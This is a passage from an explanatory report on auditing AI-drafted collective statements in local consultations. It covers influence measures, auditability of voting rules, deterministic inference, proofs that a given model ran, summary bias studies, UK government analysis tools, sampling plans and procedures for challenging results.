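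The council could also draft the statement in stages. Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements ten at a time. Measuring one resident's influence would then mean redrafting a statement from nine opinions instead of 999. Twenty runs for every resident would cost less than $20, and the effect of one opinion in ten should be much easier to distinguish from chance. The council would need to redraft the combined statement at the next level only if removing the resident changed the table's statement. However, each resident's influence would depend partly on who else was at their table.

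### What a fair distribution of influence would be

Participants can have equal influence over a collective statement that suits only one of them. Suppose a council draws one of five residents' names by lottery and publishes that person's opinion as the collective statement. Each resident has the same one in five chance of deciding everything, but the other four may disagree with the result.

A vote gives people equal chances in a different sense, because the rule treats every resident alike before the count, even though only some turn out to have been decisive. P3 and P4 lost this time, but the rule was not unfair to them. Making everyone decisive would not help. When all five accept the weekend trial, nobody can change the outcome alone, which is a sign of agreement. *Success Versus Decisiveness* argues more generally that judging a voting rule requires looking at how often people get the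 outcome they want as well as how often they are decisive. Hörner, Mayer and Napel (2024), in *Voting Rules and Voting Success in Weighted Committees and Shareholder Meetings*, similarly compare rules by how closely outcomes reflect a given voter's preferences.

If each person had equal influence on the text, a group's influence would be proportional to its size, so X and Y would have two thirds between them and Z one third. Their Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so Z has more than either of the others because no one else made Z's point. If a hundred people had agreed with X, each of them would have had about 0.006. Ye and Yoganarasimhan see this as an advantage, since a platform shouldn't pay a hundred times for the same information. But in a consultation, the hundredth person to object to a road closure gives the council more reason to take the objection seriously, even without a new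 argument. The council should therefore compare the groups' totals, and not tell people that they had little influence because many others agreed with them.

Proportional influence isn't always right. If one resident points out that ambulances use the high street to reach a clinic, that should change the statement even if nobody else mentions it. The extra weight minorities get after the critiques may be fair for a similar reason, since a revision has to address the concerns of the people who object. Someone who thinks a collective statement should work like a poll would disagree, and the embedding analysis can't show which view is correct.

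It is easier to agree on what shouldn't affect influence: how long an opinion is, how polished the writing is, or where it comes in the prompt. The council can test for these directly by shuffling the order of the opinions, or by rewriting P5's opinion in more formal English without changing its meaning, and checking whether the statement changes more than it does between ordinary runs. If a rewrite makes a difference, the system favours people who write in a certain way. These tests also don't produce individual scores, which people could try to raise by changing how they write.

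On platforms like Habermolt, where agents write opinions for their users, the measured influence may not be the participant's. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions are similar partly because they reflect the model's own view of a topic, not what the agents know about their users. Removing such an opinion measures the influence of a text that the user didn't write and may never have read. To measure the user's influence, the operator would have to change what the agent knows about the user, have it write the opinion again, and trace how that changes the collective statement.

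Neither a low influence score nor a satisfactory result is enough to decide whether a participant's complaint is justified. P3 had no influence and got their last choice, but the count shows they were outvoted. P6 got exactly what they wanted but has the stronger complaint, because the filter that deleted their message could just as easily delete one from someone who disagrees with the result.

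## Auditing whether the announced rule was followed

Suppose the council had published statement C, wider pavements, and said that the Schulze method had picked it. Each resident has seen only the ranking the model predicted for them. P1 and P2 can't disprove the council's claim even together, because the other three rankings might all put C first. If P5 joins them, they can show that three of the five rankings put A first, so the Schulze method would have picked A.

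### How many people have to compare notes

Grigoryan and Möller (2024), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, turn this into a measure. A deviation is any outcome other than the one the announced rule gives. A group detects it if the rule could not have produced that outcome whatever the people outside the group reported. The auditability index of a rule $\varphi$ is the smallest group size that is enough to expose any deviation, in the worst case:

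$$\#\varphi = \max_{\theta} \; \max_{\omega \neq \varphi(\theta)} \; \min \{ |I| : \text{group } I \text{ detects } \omega \}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for everyone's reports and $\omega$ for the false outcome.

An operator could announce that Y won a majority vote between two options when X won. If the number of voters, $N$, is odd, a group comparing ballots can be certain the announcement is false only if at least $(N+1)/2$ of its members voted for X. With fewer, everyone outside the group might have voted for Y, and then Y would have won. So at least three people must compare ballots in a vote of five, and at least 501 in a vote of 1,001, even if all 1,001 voted for X.

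Grigoryan and Möller prove that no other rule for two options that treats all voters alike has an index this low. Suppose a proposal passes unless somebody objects. One objector can expose a false announcement that it passed, but if nobody objected and the operator announces that somebody did, all 1,001 people have to come forward to disprove it.

The Schulze method can also require everyone. Suppose two people rank the statements C B A, one ranks them B A C, and two rank them A B C. B beats each of the others by 3 to 2, but the council publishes A. Any four of these people will fail to prove the error:

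- If one of the first three people is missing, that person might have ranked A first and given A a majority.
- If one of the last two is missing, that person might have ranked A C B. The majorities would then form a cycle with three equal links, and a tie-break could have picked A.

The index requires certainty, but an auditor can often accept less. If 70 of 100 ballots drawn at random from the 1,001 are against the announced winner, the chance of drawing at least that many when the count was honest is less than 1 in 25,000. But people who volunteer to compare ballots are not a random sample, since those who dislike the result are more likely to volunteer. A random sample has to be drawn from all the ballots, so either the ballots must be public or participants must trust an auditor with private ones.

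In a simulated election, participants can compare predicted rankings only if the operator shows them. The comparison lets them catch a false count but not a wrong prediction like P5's.

### Why a second run can give a different text

Recounting the same rankings always gives the same winner, apart from random tie-breaks, but a language model may give different text when asked the same question again. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Recording the random seed makes these picks repeatable, and setting the "temperature" to zero eliminates them by making the model always take the most likely token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the random picks, not numerical differences between runs.

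Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may differ. The council's statement can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at the time.

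Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to calculations that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of this method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

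*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that answers could change even when requests were sent one at a time rather than in batches, if the server reused stored calculations for the start of a prompt. *Vosti* (2026) concludes that the whole serving system has to be deterministic, including the software that schedules requests and manages stored calculations.

Several systems now attempt this. *CoRun* (2026) ran 32 prompts on each of three models, first individually and then in a batch, and got identical tokens every time. It generated at most eight tokens per prompt, while the Feynman texts diverged only at the 103rd. However, the probabilities of the chosen tokens also matched exactly, and comparing probabilities is a more sensitive test than comparing the tokens themselves.

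Requiring deterministic output can slow a shared server considerably. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed it cut the speed of all 11 requests in progress by 56%. That slowdown matters to a company with thousands of customers, but a council running one consultation on a rented machine can wait longer for its results.

If inference is deterministic and the hardware and software versions are the same, an auditor can replay the process and compare the text with the published statement. A match shows that the recorded prompt, model and seed produce that statement. If the text differs, the council can't attribute the difference to rounding. An operator that uses a commercial service usually can't offer this test. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs, and provides a seed setting and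 a "system fingerprint" to help them track changes.

### Auditing without an exact replay

An auditor who can't reproduce the drafts can still check each later step by rerunning it from its recorded input. The model that predicts rankings doesn't use random sampling, so a rerun should give almost the same scores as the original. Rounding differences could change the order of two statements only if their scores were nearly equal, and the auditor can list those cases.

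For the drafts, *DiFR* (2025) proposes a check that tolerates small differences. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and, at each point in the recorded text, compares the copy's next token with the recorded one. The copy always continues from the recorded text, so one rounding difference doesn't distort all the later comparisons. In tests, 300 tokens (about 225 words) were enough to tell almost perfectly whether a provider had compressed the model's weights to four bits each, a common way to save money.

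If the seed is missing too, the auditor can only check whether the procedure would plausibly give the published result, by running the whole procedure many times and counting the outcomes. Almost every exact wording is rare, so the auditor should decide in advance which feature to count, such as the policy the winning statement supports. If permanent closure wins in none of 100 new runs, the procedure probably selects it less than 3% of the time, and the council should explain its result. If it wins in 30 of them, the published result is not unusual, though that doesn't prove the council's run was honest.

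### Checking which model ran

All these tests require the auditor to know which model to run. The council might name one model and use another, or a company might switch models without telling the council. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money unnoticed, such as using a smaller model, compressing the weights, shortening the input or reusing a cached answer to a similar request. Shortening the input is particularly serious for an aggregator, because the last few hundred opinions might never reach the model.

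Outsiders can look for signs that a provider has substituted another model using only the text it returns. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines the task as comparing a service's outputs with those the advertised model would give, without accusing honest providers and even when dishonest ones take countermeasures. False accusations are hard to avoid because honest providers use different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) relies on the fact that such settings shift all of a provider's responses together, whereas a substitute model writes individual responses that look odd for the advertised model at any temperature. The method was tested on 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest services. But *API-TAIL* notes that no single response can reveal a provider that substitutes a cheaper model only some of the time. One collective statement is therefore not enough evidence. An auditor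 who tests the service a month later learns only which model it runs then.

Trusted hardware can provide evidence recorded when the model ran. The chip runs the model in a protected area and signs a report of which software it loaded. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this as fast, but it requires trust in the chip maker and in the design of the protected area. A signed receipt from the model company is even weaker evidence because, as Song notes, it comes from the party whose honesty is in doubt.

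### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust either company. The operator publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of model weights. It then supplies a proof with each output that those weights produced the text from the prompt. Checking the proof takes far less computation than creating it, and the checker doesn't need the weights.

Until recently, this was impractical for large models. Xia and colleagues cite a system, zkLLM, that needed over 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves a whole 4,096-token exchange with a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. Proving the exchange still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. But a council with sixteen drafts of that length could prove all of them for about a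 dollar, and an auditor could check each proof in 19 seconds on an ordinary processor core.

Sable has three limits that matter here:

- **It proves a modified model.** Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and Sable replaces these with whole numbers so that every step has one exact answer. In one test, the modified model's likeliest next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. It did almost as well on standard exams, but the council would have to use the modified version for the consultation itself.
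- **It suits only models with public weights.** Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them all.
- **The longest input Solberg tested was 16,384 tokens.** The startup Attestable currently has a similar limit, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. At 65 words per opinion, this is room for fewer than 190 opinions. A larger consultation would have to draft in stages, starting with small groups.

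Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights secret and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. Solberg notes that it proves windows of 1,024 tokens and doesn't check random sampling. It would also accept a reply the provider had cut short, so a council could drop the last paragraph of a statement and still pass the check.

Methods that need less computation also check less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a full run of a model takes 5.8 milliseconds, against 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof, but the operator reveals only the values along a path through the network. Song checks random samples of the computation and lets the provider run its normal software. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. This check may deter a company from using a cheaper model,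 but an official could still pass it after changing the meaning of a collective statement by adding the word "not".

| Method | What the checker needs | Main weakness for an aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only test | many responses from the service | can't judge a single statement |
| Rerun with the same seed | weights, full prompt and seed | rarely possible with closed models |
| Trusted hardware | the chip's signed report | depends on the chip maker |
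| Full proof | the commitment, prompt, text and proof | slow, with short inputs |
| Sampled proof | the same | can miss small changes |

### Selective reruns

An official who runs the system several times and publishes the output they prefer can pass all of these checks. The published statement came from the announced model, prompt and rule, so a replay will match it and a proof will be valid.

Rerunning the procedure won't expose an official who picked a favourite result from several runs if the procedure often gives that result, but a pattern across consultations might. If the official's favourite wins 30% of runs in each of 20 consultations, honest single runs would produce it about six times. Picking from five runs would succeed 83% of the time, or in about 17 of the 20. The chance of honest single runs producing it 17 or more times is about one in two million.

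It is better to leave the official nothing to pick from. With deterministic inference, the council can do this by letting chance choose the seed after the opinions are in:

1. The council closes the consultation, fixes the order of the opinions and publishes their hashes.
2. It takes the seed from a source it doesn't control, such as the next national lottery draw.
3. It runs the procedure with that seed.

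Officials can then repeat the run any number of times and will always get the same statement. Solberg's system can prove that the model used a seed its operator did not choose. But any other change officials make after the draw can alter the statement as a new seed would, even adding a space to the prompt or removing one duplicate opinion. The council therefore has to finish cleaning the responses before the draw.

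Without deterministic inference, the auditor needs a log of every run, including failed ones and the reasons for restarting. The council writes that log, so the auditor should compare it with the model company's usage records. If one run takes three requests for drafts and five for predicted rankings, and the company billed the council for 40 requests that afternoon, the council probably ran the procedure five times. An official could avoid this check by using a private account, but would gain nothing from extra runs if the seed were fixed.

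### Who audits, and with what access

An outside auditor, the inspector general for Chicago's Board of Education, checked more than 18,200 elementary admissions for 2016–17, and nearly 6,900 failed the audit, according to a report quoted by Grigoryan and Möller. Interviews with principals showed that many didn't know all the rules, while others knew them and broke them. Some failures may only have been paperwork errors. In Boston, a tutor, not the school system's own audit, discovered an error that had kept students from applying to selective schools.

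The council's auditor likewise needs the power to question staff as well as read files, and shouldn't answer to the department that wants the road closed. A sample of the council's records may be enough to estimate how often the model misreads people's views, but recounting a close vote requires all the rankings.

Access to the model is harder to arrange. Song points out that customers of a closed model never receive the weights, hidden prompts or seed needed to repeat a run. A council that uses a downloadable model can give the auditor a copy. One that uses a commercial service has to write access into the contract, for example by requiring the company to rerun requests while the auditor watches. The contract should also require the company to keep the exact version of the model available until the deadline for challenges.

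## Checking the result against what people said

A replay of the high street consultation would produce the same result, permanent closure, every time, but it would not show that the model had misread P5. To find that mistake, someone has to compare the records with what P5 wrote.

A result can omit a view, invent one or distort one. The auditor finds omissions by taking a response and looking for its main points in the result, and finds inventions by taking a claim in the result and looking for a response that makes it. To find distortions, the auditor has to read the response and the result side by side, because a distorted text can share nearly all its words with an accurate one. For example, the UK's Department for Transport tested whether its consultation tool was less accurate for some demographic groups and found no evidence that it was, but Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport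 shows how its AI system avoids bias* reported that the tool was "systematically less accurate" for specific groups.

Software that measures similarity can miss a summary that reverses people's positions. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, made up a short debate about office spending on doughnuts. BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped two speakers' opposing positions and 0.62 to a fair paraphrase.

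Their alternative is to give a model only the summary, ask it what each speaker said, and compare its answer with the original speech. The paraphrase then correctly scored higher than the swapped summary, at 0.56 against 0.50, but the difference is too small to settle one person's complaint. The method is better suited to averages over hundreds of speeches.

### Whose views get lost

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested language models' summaries of ordinary people's opinions. The researchers collected 300 written opinions from people in the United States on each of ten questions, on topics such as tipping and tariffs, and had five models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated a summary, partly on how well it reflected their view.

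General-purpose models predicted these ratings poorly, so the researchers trained a small model to predict them. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with the human ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the next best model. The researchers then used the small model to score summaries by 18 models.

Software identified minority opinions by picking out roughly the tenth of responses least like others on the same side or the same topic. The summaries represented these opinions worse than the rest, by 0.0364 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.0011 for randomly picked groups of the same size.

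The ratio exaggerates the problem because random groups should have a gap of almost zero, and dividing by almost zero gives a large number. The comparison shows that the gap isn't due to chance, but the gap is less than four points out of 100. An average also can't show whether the summaries represented every unusual opinion slightly worse or dropped a few completely. Part of the gap may come from the scoring model, if it is worse at recognising unusual opinions.

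Some unusual responses don't need to be in a summary, such as one from a respondent who used AI to help ferment kombucha. But a policymaker might want to know that another respondent thought tariffs were restarting useful conversations about race.

On two of the questions, the researchers also asked 1,000 people whether their opinion differed from most people's. Those who said yes were also less well represented, by up to 0.08 on tariffs. Most of them were not people the software had picked out, as the two groups overlapped by less than 10%. An auditor who searches only for unusual text will therefore miss most of the people who feel outnumbered.

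Better models did not remove the gap. It ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across models as different as GPT-5 and one with 0.6 billion parameters. These models are all at least a year old, so an operator should repeat the test on the model it uses.

Cunningham and colleagues examined whether speaking order, language and party affected how well summaries represented members of the European Parliament. They took 1,242 speeches from 50 debates in 2005 and 2006 and had five models summarise each debate. In one version, a model read the whole debate and summarised it in one step. In another, it first summarised each speech under headings such as "position" and "proposal", then combined the material under each heading, and wrote the summary from the result. The table gives scores for three of the models, calculated from the study's regression. A higher score means the summary represents a speaker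 more accurately.

| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, in stages | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Phi-4, one step | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, in stages | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

When the models worked in stages, they treated speakers more evenly, partly because those who spoke first fared worse. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on the bias.

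Staged summaries did not fix the other two biases. Speakers of languages with less text online fared worse, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Those translations may have lost some of the meaning, and the similarity measure is less reliable in these languages. Most models also represented left-of-centre parties more fully, mainly by including more of what they said. In Phi-4, this bias was measurable only with staged summaries, because the one-step summaries left out so many speakers from every party.

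Speaking order may matter less in a consultation. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no consistent effect of a comment's position when two models summarised 500 or 1,000 short comments. One possible reason is that many people make the same point, so a point that a model skips in the middle of the list will also appear elsewhere.

### Two UK government tools

Consult and the Department for Transport's CAT both propose themes, let officials revise them, and then label each response with the themes it mentions. The team that built each tool also evaluated it, so the evaluations aren't independent audits, though they describe their methods in detail.

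The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted the responses to the water review in two hours at a cost of £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of reviewers 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it had two chances to agree. Even so, if agreement means choosing exactly the same themes, Consult did better than a third group that agreed with each of the others 55% of the time, which could match at least one of them at most 77.5% of the time.

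Both teams mainly report an F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of the tool's labels that reviewers accept, with recall $R$, the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a resident supports closing the street and also asks for disabled parking, and the tool finds only the first point. For that response, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. A tool that handles most other responses perfectly will have high average scores even if it misses every request for disabled parking.

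The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, and pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The two figures come from different phases, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes in between, so the comparison may make Consult look better than it is. On responses from an outside campaign, Consult's score rose from below 0.5 in the first phase to 0.86 in the second. Better themes or less demanding reviewers could explain the rise.

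The reviewers also saw Consult's labels before choosing their own, which makes it easy to accept a plausible label. Even so, they changed the labels on 27% of responses in the second phase, adding 19,047 labels and removing 6,498. They judged that Consult missed correct labels much more often than it assigned wrong ones.

They marked another 4.5% of responses, or about 3,200, as making a point that none of the themes covered. The evaluators reasonably took this as reassurance that the list wasn't missing a common theme. An auditor looking for rare views should start with those 3,200 responses.

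The Department for Transport, which built CAT with the Alan Turing Institute, tested it with and without showing reviewers its labels. When human analysts worked independently, CAT found 124 of their 165 themes, and its labels scored 0.75. When reviewers started from CAT's labels and corrected them, the score was 0.93. The second test used different questions and, for most of them, an improved version of the tool, so seeing the labels doesn't explain the whole difference. The 0.75 score is still the safer guide to how often CAT and an independent reader would agree. CAT generally agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, so the score is reasonable.

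Accuracy, measured by F1, differed little between demographic groups. The Department for Transport compared groups by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language, using 3,612 responses to three questions. No difference was larger than about 0.03, and the only statistically significant ones were higher scores for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents than for white respondents. F1 was 0.01 lower for the 129 people whose main language wasn't English, but given the margin of error, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.05 lower to 0.03 higher.

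The respondents came from a website for paid research participants, so they probably write more fluently than many people who answer consultations. Only 11 were 70 or over. Human analysts had supplied the themes, so the test can't show whether CAT misses some groups' concerns when it proposes themes itself. Consult's evaluation did check this for disability, and reviewers found that no theme fitted 4.41% of responses from disabled people and 4.39% from others.

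Horton (2026) reports in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* that the department has since rolled out CAT. The department runs about 55 consultations a year, and an average from past tests can't show whether the tool made a serious mistake in any one of them.

### How many responses to check

Suppose 1,000 residents respond to the next high street consultation. The auditor draws 300 responses at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding none is about $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

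The auditor has to decide beforehand what counts as an error. If every disputed label counts, there will be dozens of errors, as the Consult reviews suggest. It is more useful to count only serious errors, such as recording an opponent as a supporter or leaving out a person's main point. Six such errors in 300 would suggest a rate of 2%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 4%.

A random sample can easily miss rare views. If ten of the 1,000 residents mention ambulance access and the auditor reads 100 responses, the chance of missing all ten is

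$$\binom{990}{100} \Big/ \binom{1000}{100} \approx 0.35$$

The auditor would have to read about 260 responses to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. CAT's sample-size calculator can also give a sample too small to include rare views. For 5,000 responses and 15 themes that each appear in at least 5% of responses, it gives a sample size of 120. A sample of that size would have about a 30% chance of missing a view that appears in only 1% of responses.

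Rare views therefore need their own sample. A plan for 1,000 responses might look like this:

| What to check | How many | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Responses drawn at random | 300 | the overall error rate |
| Responses that fit no theme or are least like the others | 100 | rare views missing from the result |
| Responses from people who say most others disagree with them | 50 | minority views in ordinary wording |
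| Responses from a small group at particular risk, such as people writing in a second language | all, here 50 | errors that mainly affect that group |
| Claims in the published result | all | inventions and distortions |

This comes to at most 500 responses. CAT's users took between one and five hours to review 100, so 500 would take 5 to 25 hours. The auditor should calculate the error rate from the random sample alone, because the other samples deliberately include difficult cases. Some readers should label responses without seeing the tool's labels, and two people should label some of the same responses to show how often careful readers disagree.

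A model's confidence is a poor guide to which responses to check. CAT's developers found that the models' confidence was near the maximum for every label they tested, including ones that reviewers rejected. They suggest checking responses that several models label differently instead. CAT also gives a confidence interval for how common each theme is. The interval shows how much the figure would vary with a different sample of responses, but it doesn't account for wrong labels.

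In a consultation with 50,000 responses, checking 300 at random would measure the overall error rate about as well as it would with 1,000 responses. But the sample would have only a 6% chance of including a view that ten people hold. Campaigns can also crowd out other responses. In the water review, they significantly increased the number of answers to some questions, according to the *Interim summary of responses*, so the auditor should sample campaign responses separately.

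### Linking each claim to its sources

Published claims are much quicker to check if each one links to the responses behind it. Suppose the council writes that "residents want the high street closed permanently" and links this to quotes from P1, P2 and P5. Software can confirm that the quotes appear in the original responses. A person then reads those responses and finds that P5 asked for a trial first.

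A link can show that a response supports a claim, but not that the response caused the model to write it. It also doesn't show how many people disagree. A claim about "most residents" needs a count, with links to the responses on each side. If the model invents a proposal, it might link to a response that is only vaguely related, so the auditor has to read the linked passage as well as confirm that it exists.

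Each response should also link to the parts of the result that reflect it. A response without a link may have been left out, and the council can publish the number of unlinked responses.

CAT keeps a trail from each final theme back to the earlier themes that the models merged into it, with a comment explaining each merger. Officials who used the tool liked this. The auditor can use the trail to see where the models merged "wider pavements for wheelchair users" into "better pavements" and lost the mention of wheelchair users. A model wrote the comments, so the auditor should also check them against the responses.

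### Working in groups small enough to check

Even with links, nobody can easily judge whether one statement is fair to 1,000 opinions. Tessler and colleagues propose tables of ten, which would make this easier. For 1,000 people, the system would write 111 statements over three levels, with only ten inputs per statement, and participants could inspect all of them. P5 could check their table's statement against the other nine opinions in a few minutes.

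If ambulance access is missing from the final statement, the auditor can find the level at which it disappeared. But the extra levels create more chances to lose it. Ten people who mention it will probably be spread across nearly as many tables, each of them sitting with nine other people. Even if half of their tables keep the point, the few statements that mention it may be outnumbered again at the next level. A separate list of rare points, passed up unchanged from every table, would prevent this.

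The way people are divided also matters. Suppose each statement follows the majority of its ten inputs. A side then needs six of the ten people to win a table, six of the ten tables to win a group, and six of the ten groups to win the final statement. In the worst case, $6 \times 6 \times 6 = 216$ people could outvote the other 784. Random seating makes this extremely unlikely, so the council should assign tables by a public draw and record who sat where.

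Tessler and colleagues say that this approach still needs testing in real deliberations. The European Parliament results on speaking order are encouraging, but those summaries began with single speeches and sorted their contents under fixed headings. Cunningham and colleagues also cite earlier research in which working in stages improved summaries of scientific papers but worsened summaries of other kinds of text. Before relying on tables of ten, a council could run the same opinions through both methods and have the auditor check both results against the same sample of responses.

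## Letting participants challenge a result

An auditor who reads 300 of 1,000 responses leaves 700 unread, but the people who wrote them know what they meant to say. A challenge route lets the council use that knowledge. It also gives P5 a way to get a particular mistake corrected, which a random sample might miss.

### Grounds and remedies

Residents could complain about at least five kinds of mistake, and each needs a different check and a different remedy.

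| Ground | Example | What the reviewer compares | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread input | the software cut off half of P3's opinion | the original and the text the model received | restore the text and rerun the steps that used it |
| Wrong predicted ranking | the model put the weekend trial last for P5 | the prediction and P5's own ranking | replace the ranking and recount |
| Unfaithful statement | the statement mentions a shuttle bus that nobody proposed | the sentence and the responses behind it | amend or delete the sentence |
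| Misapplied rule | the council announces C although A won | the count and the announced rule | publish the right winner |
| Exclusion | the spam filter deleted P6's message | the message and the filter's criteria | put the message back and count it |

A recount takes seconds. Restoring an opinion to the drafting step is more disruptive, because the model writes a new set of drafts and the winning draft may change by chance. The council can limit the disruption by keeping the old drafts and predicting how P3 or P6 would rank them. It then needs new drafts only if the restored opinion contains a view that none of the old drafts express.

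A statement can also report residents' views faithfully and still be wrong about the facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. In their 2026 paper, they suggest letting participants attach notes that dispute factual claims, and using the same kind of aggregation to find the notes with broad support. For example, if residents wrongly believe that buses have no other route, deleting that belief from the statement would misreport what they think, but a note would correct the error and leave their opinion as they gave it.

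Who may complain should depend on what the complaint is about. Anyone can point out a miscount or an invented shuttle bus, including people who never took part. Only P5, or someone P5 authorises, should be able to change P5's ranking. The council can't restrict complaints to people on its list of participants, because that would exclude P6, whom the filter kept off the list. Claims that the consultation was unlawful should go to court, and objections to the Schulze method itself should wait until the procedure is next revised.

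### When a valid complaint changes nothing

Correcting P5's ranking to B A C makes the weekend trial the winner. Now suppose the model also got P4's ranking wrong, giving C B A when the true ranking is B C A. P4's complaint is as valid as P5's, and the council should correct this error too. But correcting P4's ranking alone wouldn't change the result. Closure would still beat both other statements by 3 to 2, because P4 ranks it last either way.

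The council still owes P4 an accurate record and a reply. The correction increases the trial's lead over wider pavements from 3–2 to 4–1, which would matter if closure proved too expensive and the council turned to its second choice. The reply should admit the mistake and explain why the result stands. If the model misread two residents out of five, it may have misread others, so the council should ask the other three to confirm their rankings.

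Complaints that would not change a result individually can change it together. P6 wanted permanent closure, so restoring P6's message adds a vote for A over B.

| Complaints the council upholds | Closure against trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 to 2 | closure |
| P4's | 3 to 2 | closure |
| P6's | 4 to 2 | closure |
| P5's | 2 to 3 | trial |
| P5's and P6's | 3 to 3 | tie |

If the council dismissed P6's complaint as irrelevant and later upheld P5's, it would publish the trial as the result even though closure had just as much support. It should therefore collect complaints until the deadline, make every valid correction and then recount once.

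In a larger consultation, a few complaints can be a reason to check everyone's ranking. Suppose the winner leads the runner-up by 520 to 480, so 21 people would have to switch to reverse the result. The council asks 100 participants, picked at random, to check their rankings. Five say that the model wrongly put the winner ahead of the runner-up, and nobody reports the opposite mistake. Correcting those five rankings doesn't change the winner, but the same rate among all 1,000 participants would mean about 50 such errors. The true number could plausibly be from under 20 to over 100, so the council can't be confident in the result until it asks the other 900.

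### Correcting rankings before the count

If people can correct their rankings only after the council announces the result, a reviewer may not be able to tell an error from a change of mind. In the original Habermas Machine experiments, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of discussions. For example, P5 might have preferred closure when writing but preferred the trial a week later.

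People who know the result also know which false corrections would help them. Suppose P4 really puts wider pavements first, and the council has corrected P5's ranking, so the trial is winning. P1 and P2 could both falsely claim to prefer pavements to the trial. Pavements would then beat the trial by 3 to 2, the majorities would form a cycle, and closure could win the tie-break.

Having people confirm their rankings before the count reduces both problems. The ranking P5 confirms is P5's vote, so nobody has to decide whether the prediction was right. Tessler and colleagues also suggest that the system ask participants clarifying questions when its predictions of their preferences are uncertain.

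Few people will carefully check a ranking of sixteen drafts, so the council could ask only about the closest comparisons between leading drafts. In the high street case, asking all five residents whether they prefer closure or the trial is enough, and P5 doesn't have to notice a mistake or complain. The council should ask without showing the prediction, since people may accept a plausible ranking without much thought. This method still misses a draft that the model wrongly placed near the bottom for everyone.

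### The critique round

The Habermas Machine's critique round works somewhat like an appeal, because participants comment on the winning statement and the models then revise it. In three rounds of experiments with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. The separate test in which some revisions ignored the critiques suggests that the critiques improved the text, and that participants didn't favour the revision only because they had put work into it.

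This step is useful for challenging a result because everyone gets a turn, nobody has to prove an error, and the result can change within minutes. P5, for example, could simply write "I wanted a trial first".

But P5 wouldn't get a reply, or find out whether the model had misread the original opinion. If it had, the same model would also interpret the critique. Participants critique only the text they see, so the critique step can't reveal a deleted message or a miscount. Since about a third of choices went to the first statement, an operator should keep that statement on the ballot.

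Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, point out that when people dispute a model's answer by writing to it, nothing guarantees the effect they want. In their system, the language model only lists arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. A fixed formula does the rest. If the claim starts at 0.5, and the combined strengths are $s$ for it and $a$ against it, the final score is

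$$0.5 + 0.5\,(s - a)$$

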